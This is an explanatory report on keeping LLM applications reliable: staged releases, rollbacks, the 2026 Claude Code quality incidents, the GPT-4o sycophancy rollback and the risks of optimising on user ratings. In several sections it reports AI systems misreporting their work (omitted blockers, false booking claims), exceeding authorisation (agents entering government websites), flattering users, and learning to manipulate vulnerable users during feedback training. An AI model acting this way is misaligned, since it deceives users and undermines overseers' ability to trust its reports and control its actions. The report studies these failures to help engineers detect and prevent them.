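A company that uses another company's model usually can't wait for the supplier to retrain it, but it can often compensate for the model's faults in its own application. OpenAI took the same approach with its own model in November 2026. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed more often than its predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in the coding agent Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

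This was much quicker than training a new model, and OpenAI can remove the instructions at any time. But the fix only applies in Codex. Another company that builds on GPT-6.2 Astra has to write and test its own instructions, because the model itself still has the fault.

The shop could have the same problem if its order system went down and the assistant told a customer it had arranged a return. The shop could instruct the assistant to admit whatever it failed to do. It could also use code to block any reply that confirms a return when the trace shows the returns tool failed. The code is more dependable here because it works even when the model ignores the instruction.

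The next model may not need such a patch, but the instruction stays in the prompt and may interfere with something else. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their prompts and the descriptions of the agent's skills to avoid bloat. If the shop records which failures each instruction was meant to prevent, it can remove the instruction after changing models and rerun those cases.

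### How far repair can run without people

GEPA and Pioneer Agent can already propose a change, test it and reject it without help. Pioneer Agent's runs took one to twelve hours and cost $3 to $55. The main limit of both systems is that neither checks whether the score is valid, even when it comes from an outdated reference dataset.

They also make mistakes that a person would probably catch. In one Pioneer Agent run, accuracy fell to 11% because the evaluation left out the required system prompt, despite explicit instructions to include it. GEPA kept a prompt that was nearly half memorised answers because the score did not penalise them.

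An average doesn't show whether a trade-off is acceptable either. When GEPA improved 287 reports and made 147 worse, the mean score rose, but somebody would have to read the 147 to learn whether they now contained a dangerous error. For the shop, ten friendlier replies don't make up for one overlooked electric shock. The team can turn some of these judgements into tests that must always pass, but only for harms it has thought of.

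The sorting step is a good candidate for automatic repair, because each ticket has a correct department and staff can reroute mistakes. An agent could revise the prompt overnight and leave the new version for the team, with a list of every case that newly passes or fails. The agent should not have permission to edit the evals, the judge's rubric or the held-out cases, since loosening a test is often the easiest way to pass it.

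## Releasing a change and reversing it

Releasing a newly approved prompt for the sorting step to every customer at once would expose about 10,000 conversations a month to any problems the tests missed. Teams therefore usually release changes in stages. They run the new version on saved cases, then on live messages without showing anyone its replies, then for a few customers, and finally for everyone. Before they start, they also prepare a way to switch back to the old version.

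### What belongs to a version

Several parts determine how the assistant behaves, and different people change them at different times. The software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends listing them in a manifest, a short file that names the prompt version, the model, the date of the search index and a hash of the tool descriptions (a short code that changes if anyone edits them). The shop should also include settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers. A change to reasoning effort caused Anthropic almost five weeks of trouble.

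With a manifest, a team tests and releases the prompt and model as one combination. Otherwise, one person may test a new prompt on Monday while a colleague tests a new model, and the team may release both on Tuesday. Each change would have passed its own tests, but nobody would have tested the two together.

### The release path

The regression set contains cases that the assistant already handles correctly, including old failures that the team has fixed. Running it puts no customer at risk and catches known faults that return, but it can't catch a change that nobody wrote a check for. tianpan.co's *Canary Deploys for LLM Upgrades* (2026) describes a new model that renamed a field in its output from "summary" to "exec_summary". The evals looked fine, but every report lost its summary, and the team found out from a customer three days later. The team had a check on the output format but had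 forgotten to make releases depend on it. The blog says this happens at companies with sophisticated release processes, but it doesn't name any.

In shadow mode, the application sends each incoming message to both the live version and the new version. Users see only the live version's replies, but the team can grade the new version's. This tests the new version on questions that the regression set lacks, but it doubles the number of model calls, and somebody has to match up the pairs of replies. tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026) therefore reserves shadow mode for major changes such as a new model, a restructured prompt or new tools.

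A shadow version must not be able to take real actions. If it could use the refund tool, a customer owed £40 would receive £80, once from each version. The shop can let it look up orders but replace the refund tool with a dummy that always returns "accepted", though the test will then miss any fault that involves the real payment system. Long conversations are also hard to test, because the customer's second message responds to the live version's first reply. Customers never see the shadow version's replies, so the shop gets no complaints about them.

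Customers first see the new version in a canary release. The blog suggests starting with 1% of traffic, or 0.1% if mistakes could be serious, then moving to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Each customer should stay on one version, or they could get two different answers about the same kettle. arc42's *canary deployment*, a guide for software architects, recommends comparing the canary group with an equally large group on the old version. If a postal strike doubles complaints that week, they will double in both groups, so the increase won't be mistaken for an effect of the new version.

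Those percentages suit services with far more traffic than the shop, for which 1% is about 23 conversations a week. A fault that affects one conversation in ten has a 91% chance of appearing at least once that week, but a fault that affects one in a hundred has only a 21% chance. At 20% of traffic, the chance of the rarer fault appearing rises to 99%. The shop should therefore start with a larger share or wait longer at each step, and someone still has to recognise the fault when it appears.

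Waiting before widening a release, which engineers call a soak period, also leaves time for evidence that arrives late. The customer with the three-week-old toaster complained a week after the assistant's mistake. By then, a team that widened the release every day would have released the change to all its customers.

devfloor9's *Deployment Strategies* suggests a canary for limiting risk and an A/B test for proving that the new version is better, which takes the much larger samples calculated earlier. Its example of a canary alarm goes off when fewer than 95% of requests succeed for ten minutes. Unless "succeed" means more than returning a reply, such an alarm misses wrong answers, just as an ordinary dashboard does.

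### Rolling back

Langfuse, which makes tools for LLM applications, keeps every version of a prompt and labels the one in use. Moving the label back restores the old prompt without redeploying the application. A team can also keep the old and new versions in two complete environments and switch all traffic back to the old one. arc42 recommends practising rollbacks by releasing a deliberately bad build, such as one with a 5% error rate, and checking that the system returns to the old version before more customers get the bad one.

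The software company BoundaryML (2025) advises teams to roll back immediately and investigate later. That is sensible as long as going back is cheap, since a false alarm only delays an improvement, whereas an investigation leaves customers with the fault until it ends. (OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 is the best-known example of a rollback.)

The team can't always go back to an earlier version, because the supplier may have retired the old model. Restoring a whole manifest can also do harm. If the shop released a new version on 3 June and goes back to the one from 30 May, it also restores the old search index, and the assistant starts quoting the 30-day returns period again. The team should restore the old prompt and model but keep the current policy documents, then run the policy cases on that combination, because it may never have tested them together.

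### When the agent has already acted

If the faulty version only wrote text, rolling it back stops the damage, although customers may hold the shop to what that version promised. If it paid refunds, a rollback doesn't recover the money. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which a developer can restore after only some actions. For example, looking up an order changes nothing, and the shop can cancel a return label, but it can't recall an email it has sent.

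The usual remedy is the "saga", a database technique that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. It splits a long transaction into small steps and gives each step a second operation that undoes it. To replace a faulty kettle, the assistant might reserve a new one and then book a courier. To reverse this, the software cancels the courier and releases the reserved kettle. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using a language model to work out the details that each undo operation needs. If the model supplied the wrong order number, the undo operation would cancel another customer's courier.

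If the refund tool times out after the assistant has sent a request, the refund may or may not have gone through, and trying again could pay the customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this blind retry with reconciliation, in which the agent treats the outcome as unknown until the payment service's records confirm it. An agent restored from a saved state may also repeat a refund, because it has no record of the first one. One system in that study, ACRFence, logs irreversible actions to prevent this, but it works only if someone has identified which actions are irreversible. Another, Planarian, records an undo action for each remote change, and depends on those undo actions existing and succeeding.

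If the assistant keeps notes on customers, restoring the old prompt does not correct errors the faulty version saved in them. The faulty version may have saved "entitled to return within 30 days" for someone who wasn't, and the old version will read that note and repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that a rollback can also make true notes false. For example, "Courier booked" is no longer true if the shop cancels the courier as part of the rollback.

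*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes that every outside action should carry a link to the records that justified it. The shop could then find all the refunds that depended on one bad note. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism. A small team could get much of the benefit by attaching the manifest's version number to every note and every action. It could also hold the new version's refunds for a day during the canary release, so that it could still cancel them.

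### Claude Code in March and April 2026

For about seven weeks in spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traced the decline to three changes in the product. The underlying Claude models hadn't changed, and companies that used them directly, as the shop does, weren't affected.

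| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

**Reasoning effort.** At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at medium, and after more complaints the company reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". The tests had measured the loss of quality,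 so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* isn't quite right to conclude that internal evals caught none of the three problems. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss, and a canary release with two groups of users might have revealed this.

**Deleted reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. Anthropic also caches text it has already processed, so that the next message costs less. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the conversation and the system has to process all of it again. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour and uses up a significant part of their allowance with the next message.

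Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning from a session once, when a user resumed it after more than an hour. A bug caused the program to keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken earlier actions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also kept the session from matching the cached text, which probably explains why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

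Opus 4.7 writes more than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions, and Anthropic released the line on the same day as the model.

### Why nobody caught them

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short automated tests could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

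A fault like this is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a tenth of sessions go idle for an hour, and the bug raises the complaint rate in those sessions from 4% to 8%. The overall rate rises only from 4% to 4.4%. A team would have to look at resumed sessions separately to notice the bug, and it would do so only if it already suspected them.

The overlapping dates made the complaints harder to interpret. In late March, users who left sessions open overnight had two problems, lower effort and a forgetful agent, while those who started a new session each time had only the lower effort. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the first group still had the forgetful agent. Both problems were gone by 11 April, but five days later the length limit arrived together with a new model, so users couldn't tell which of the two had changed the answers. Anthropic had begun investigating in early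 March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

Comparing this week with last week works badly when several things have changed. A canary release avoids much of this difficulty. If Anthropic had given the deletion change to one group on 26 March and withheld it from another, both groups would have had the same effort setting, so a difference between them would have pointed to the deletion change.

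InfoQ also reports that Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Users who keep their own traces can therefore detect a supplier's unannounced change, at least if they have thousands of sessions.

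### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found the effect of the length limit through ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure what it does. Engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evals than they had before the release. One eval showed a 3% drop with the limit in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in its next release. The same drop in two models is less likely to be chance than a drop in one, though Anthropic gave no margin of error.

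The method needs many runs because a 40-line prompt requires testing 41 versions, the full prompt and 40 that each omit one line. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two harmless lines will look harmful, so the team should retest any suspicious line on fresh cases. Removing one line at a time can also miss the combined effects of several lines. For example, if two instructions both make the model too brief, removing either one may change nothing. Anthropic said the length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes.

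Anthropic announced several new controls:

| Control | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| More staff use exactly the version that the public gets | Internal experiments that hid the deletion bug |
| The automated code reviewer can read more of the related code | The deletion bug, which spanned several systems |
| A broad set of evals on each model for every change to the system prompt, with continued ablations | The length limit, which passed a narrower set |
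| New tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes | Prompt edits that are hard to trace |
| Instructions meant for one model apply only to that model | The length limit, which also reached older models |
| Soak periods, more evals and gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence | The lower effort setting and the length limit |

The evidence for the improved code reviewer is one bug, which Opus 4.7 found when Anthropic gave it the faulty change and enough of the surrounding code, and which Opus 4.6 missed. Engineers would also need to know how many false alarms the reviewer raises on good changes. The last control depends on somebody recognising that a change might reduce intelligence. That risk was clear for the lower effort setting, but Anthropic designed the deletion of old reasoning as an efficiency improvement, and a team could easily have exempted it. Releasing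 every change gradually would be slower but wouldn't rely on that judgement.

Some users doubted that the third problem was over. One wrote on Reddit that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and built a script to counteract them and several other faults. InfoQ treats the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but this evidence is weak because only one person judged the results and the script changed several things at once.

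Others objected to the delay. According to Fortune (2026), some users complained that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their reports. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need a warning during an incident more than a detailed explanation weeks later. A programmer who knows the tool may be faulty can check its work more carefully or switch to another one.

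### Faults below the application

Anthropic had published a similar account in September 2025, but those faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, one bug misrouted 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models, and a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs for a particular chip) affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The longest problem lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*.

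Anthropic's evals missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An eval that checks only the finished program will pass an agent that wrote a garbled line and then repaired it, even though the user saw the garbled line. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that its controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users haven't reported as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs.

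Anthropic promised more sensitive evals, evals in more places, and better tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy. The programmer Mike Hearn objected on the forum Hacker News that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests for this code and was relying even more on evals. His objection is a good one for the compiler fault, which affected the step that picks the most probable tokens. A unit test can check that step because it has a right answer.

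These faults were a greater risk to the shop than those in Claude Code. Its answers would have got worse while its manifest stayed the same, so restoring an earlier version would not have helped. Its best protection would have been a second supplier's model, with a prompt already tested on it. Suppliers also change how they run a model on purpose. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announcing changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol "more efficient across the board". The model kept the same name.

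### Other incidents

Anthropic's two accounts are good evidence of how a fault can get past each stage, but they can't show how often staged release works. Both describe the company's own failures, and companies rarely write postmortems about bad changes they stopped in time, so the public would probably never have heard of failures that gradual release prevented.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI found several small causes, rather than a single one, when it investigated users' complaints that its coding agent Codex had declined. The team spent a week testing possible causes. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More users were having conversations so long that Codex had to summarise them and continue from the summary, and quality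 fell with each summary. Evals of two months of prompt changes showed no harm. The team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as the public. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on for some users, because each flag multiplied the combinations of settings that could be at fault.

Later incidents are less well documented. In *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Editor J quotes posts by Sottiaux saying that OpenAI had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex in May 2026. OpenAI published no formal postmortem. In August, ChatGPT subscribers noticed that a much smaller model was answering some of their messages. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, states that OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had diverted about 3% of turns on two paid settings.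 In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, another user reported that the interface had still named the larger model. If so, even a trace that records which model answered can be wrong.

Failures that produce error messages end much sooner than those that don't. OpenAI reported that an incompatible configuration update on 25 July 2026 disrupted ChatGPT and Codex for two periods totalling about 85 minutes, and everything had recovered within three hours of the first errors. Claude Code's deletion bug, which produced no error message, lasted 15 days.

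In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, telling CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model was less lazy than before but worse at truthfully reporting what it had done and at asking for permission.

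## When user feedback steers the application wrong

In spring 2026, Claude Code's users correctly complained about faults that Anthropic's tests had missed. Users' approval is a less reliable guide than their complaints. A year earlier, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in a trial, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people and urged them to act on impulse.

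### Why people approve of bad answers

The toaster customer might give a thumbs-up to the wrong answer about returns and a thumbs-down to the right one. Either rating would accurately reflect how the customer felt on reading the reply but would mislead the team.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for such ratings. People like replies that support what they already think. They rate a reply straight away, although the harm may appear much later. They can't see everything the application did, such as a failed tool call. A few may rate dishonestly to teach the application bad behaviour.

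Annoyed users are also more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones. This bias may not cancel out when a team compares two versions, because a new version can also change who rates. In the earlier example, the assistant served 900 of 1,000 customers well and got 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so 47% of the ratings were positive. Suppose the shop then gives it a warmer tone. It now serves only 850 customers well, but 2% of them leave a rating instead of 1%, while the rate among dissatisfied customers stays at 10%. The shop gets 17 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, so the positive share rises to 53% even though 50 more customers had a bad experience.

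### How optimisation widens the gap

Ratings are a proxy for what the team really wants. A flawed proxy does limited damage while the team only monitors it. But once the team starts changing the assistant to raise its ratings, the team will favour any behaviour that raises them, including flattery.

Suppose each reply's rating is the sum of its real benefit and its charm, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the team picks the higher-rated of two replies, the rating rises by 0.8 on average and the benefit by 0.4. If it picks the highest-rated of 100, the rating rises by 3.5 and the benefit by 1.8. On average, half of each rating gain comes from charm, so the gap between rating and benefit grows as the team chooses from more replies.

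In this example, customers are still better off. They are worse off when the more pleasing answer is less helpful, as it is whenever the correct answer is unwelcome.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained its updates. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. It often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one update.

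The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with people too much.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the scores are

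honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*; flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The honest reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at 20%, and each of two changes would raise it by 10 percentage points. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69, so each change would pass its own test. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

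The finished update did well in OpenAI's offline evals and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the test relied partly on thumbs ratings and the model had just been through training that rewarded thumbs-up. This was rather like testing a prompt on the cases the team had used to choose it.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls "vibe checks". Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, yet no pre-release eval measured it. The company had to choose between good metrics and its testers' vague unease. It launched the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

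The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI watched user feedback among other signals that weekend, so feedback may have helped expose the fault as well as cause it. OpenAI doesn't say which signals convinced it. If feedback did both, one plausible explanation is that the trial mostly counted reactions, while people who complain after a release describe what went wrong.

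OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later added the combination of changes as a cause, but called this an early assessment. Neither account includes an ablation that removes the thumbs reward and measures the remaining sycophancy. The case is therefore strong evidence that a version users like in a trial can have a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the new reward caused it.

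### OpenAI's promise and GPT-6.1 Astra

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the model was human judgement. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also promised to add evals for sycophancy, offer an opt-in trial phase and announce even subtle updates.

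By the time of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it. On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who confirmed that the model was less lazy but fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work.

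Users notice a lazy model at once, but they may never find out about an action an agent leaves out of its report, so ratings could easily have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI hasn't said that user feedback caused the faults, and the reports don't mention a trial with users. The hard part of the 2025 promise was blocking a model that users had already liked, and this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would do that.

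The company faced other pressures besides the promise. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day.

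Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while the Milwaukee Sun calls it a cancellation. Both descriptions fit, because OpenAI dropped this version but said it would build later ones on the same base model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though it had a worse record of mentioning obstacles, so the company evidently doesn't block a launch over every decline in honest reporting.

### Training on simulated users

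At OpenAI, other reward signals competed with users' ratings, but Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on ratings alone. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the model held conversations and was trained on the best- and worst-rated ones, and the updated model was used in the next round. The training method, KTO, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is what thumbs ratings provide.

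In one setting, the model had to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to discourage the user from taking the trip by asking about the weather in New York. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use and theft by users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been almost entirely well behaved.

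A model can learn to give such replies even when few users reward them. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users did, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The effect also occurred when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

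Like Claude Code's deletion bug, this fault would barely show in an average. Even if every reply to those 2% of users is harmful, the overall pass rate falls by at most two points, too little for the shop's 200 test cases to detect reliably. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. First, they mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to change the behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, and GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising this behaviour. A team that filters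 training data with an LLM judge should therefore grade the result another way, preferably with people.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help much. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who found such reasoning in a trace could be falsely reassured.

The experiments show what training on ratings can do but don't measure how often it happens. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable and admit that one of their settings was unrealistic. The models are old and small, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and others, conducted with real people, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and programming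 questions.

### What ratings can still teach

Even after April 2025, OpenAI still describes ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ratings cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for.

The value of user feedback depends on what the user can judge. In 21 of the 38 failures from the shop's error analysis, the assistant asked again for an order number or ignored a request for a human. Customers recognise these failures immediately, so a version that gets fewer thumbs-down for them has probably improved. In another 11, the assistant gave a wrong policy or promised a refund that the shop didn't owe. Customers often can't recognise these failures, and sometimes like them. In five more, the assistant gave instructions for the wrong product, which customers discover only when they try to follow them.

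Staff corrections are better training data for policy questions because staff can look up the rule. The shop could use customers' ratings to judge how the assistant treats people, and staff edits to judge whether its answers are correct.

### Whose expectations count

Suppose a customer who got an electric shock from a kettle asks the assistant for an advertisement that calls it "fully working". The customer would give a good advertisement a thumbs-up. The model's supplier may forbid help with fraud, and the shop would not want to be associated with the sale. The buyer has the most to lose but isn't part of the conversation, so can't rate it. The people who run the government websites that OpenAI's agents entered were in the same position.

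Users also disagree with each other. OpenAI concluded that a single default personality couldn't suit 500 million people. It planned to offer a choice of personalities and to look for ways of bringing "democratic feedback" into the defaults. This is a good answer for tone, but customers can't choose a personality for which the returns period is longer. The shop could divide the decisions like this:

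| Question | Who or what settles it | What ratings can change |
|---|---|---|
| How friendly or brief the replies are | The customer, within limits set by the shop | The default |
| Who gets a refund | The shop, within the law | How the assistant explains the policy; perhaps the policy itself, if the shop agrees |
| Whether the assistant has booked a return | The booking records | Nothing |
| Whether to help with something dangerous or dishonest | The strictest of the law, the supplier's rules and the shop's rules | Nothing, though complaints may reveal cases that the rules missed |

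### Keeping ratings in their place

A written specification helps enforce this division only if somebody tests whether the application follows it. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy, but the April update passed because no eval tested for sycophancy. The shop should have at least one eval for every rule it would not break to get better ratings.

Such rules work best as fixed limits that a version must meet before the team compares ratings. If honesty is only one reward among several, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh a loss of honesty, as it did in the example with *w* at 40%.

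Delayed measures deal with ratings that come too early. The shop could wait three weeks, check whether the warehouse accepted each return the assistant promised, and count the promise as a failure if it didn't, however the customer rated it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an instant rating, but it still measures approval, and someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for years.

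Sometimes no delayed measure exists yet. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), OpenAI indefinitely halted its "adult mode" in March 2026 because it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. Many users would presumably have approved of the feature.

Expert reviewers can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure, but a company that stopped every launch over a vague concern would release very little. A tester's concern could instead trigger a quick, specific test. For GPT-4o, staff could have written 50 messages in which somebody proposes a reckless plan, collected replies from the old and new versions, and graded them without knowing which version wrote each reply. This would have taken perhaps a day and given the testers evidence to weigh against the A/B results.

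### The company's judgement and the user's

All these checks let a company overrule what users say they like, and users may reasonably object. Adults can decide for themselves whether they want encouragement or criticism. Companies also have their own interests. The shop's rule against promising refunds, for example, mostly protects the shop.

The objection is strong for tone and for decisions about a person's own life, but weak when the user's approval depends on a false belief. The simulated traveller who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that didn't exist probably wouldn't have if they had seen the trace. A fair test is whether users would still approve if they knew what the application had done. This test relies on users' own values and corrects only their information.

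Some fully informed users would still choose flattery. If the shop or a supplier wants to respect that choice, a setting that users switch on themselves is better evidence of it than a pattern in their ratings. The setting also makes the model's behaviour easier to check, because the team can read a sample of conversations with it on. Williams and colleagues warn that a model that adapts to individuals can behave harmfully with only a few of them.

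Even if ratings decided everything, the company would still choose which reactions to count and how much weight to give them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that no private company should be making it. Companies profit from having the best model on the market, and some users reacted to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

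Consumer law sets some limits on a kitchen shop's system prompt, even though no government will review the wording. If the law entitles a customer to a refund for a faulty kettle, the shop must pay it even if a version of the assistant that talks people out of refunds gets better ratings.

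## Closing the loop inside enterprises

The kitchen-appliance shop has a small team, so whoever notices a bad reply can open the trace, ask the head of support what the rule is and change the prompt the same afternoon. In a company with thousands of employees, the person who notices the fault may lack both permission to read the conversation and authority to correct the document that caused it.

### What teams with agents in use do

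In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how companies build and check agents that already have users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in final trials. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems had reached a trial or full use.

Four of their percentages are widely quoted, but each has a denominator below 86. The last column gives 95% intervals calculated from the counts, which account only for chance variation.

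| Finding | Share | Base | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers | 57–86% |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers | 56–79% |
| The team prompts an off-the-shelf model without fine-tuning it | 70% | 20 interviews | 48–85% |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews | 53–89% |

The 74% figure shows how many teams use human checks. It is weaker evidence that they "depend primarily on human evaluation", as the paper's summary puts it, because the survey question let people tick several methods and 52% ticked LLM judges. Much of the human checking happens in live use, where an engineer or a nurse approves each output before anyone acts on it.

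Pan and colleagues use "benchmark" to mean a set of tasks with expected outputs, which is close to a reference dataset. So the 15 of 20 teams without a benchmark had skipped part of step 1 of Reganti and Badam's loop. They relied on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring instead. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, four assembled it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, and one started from scratch with experts' labels.

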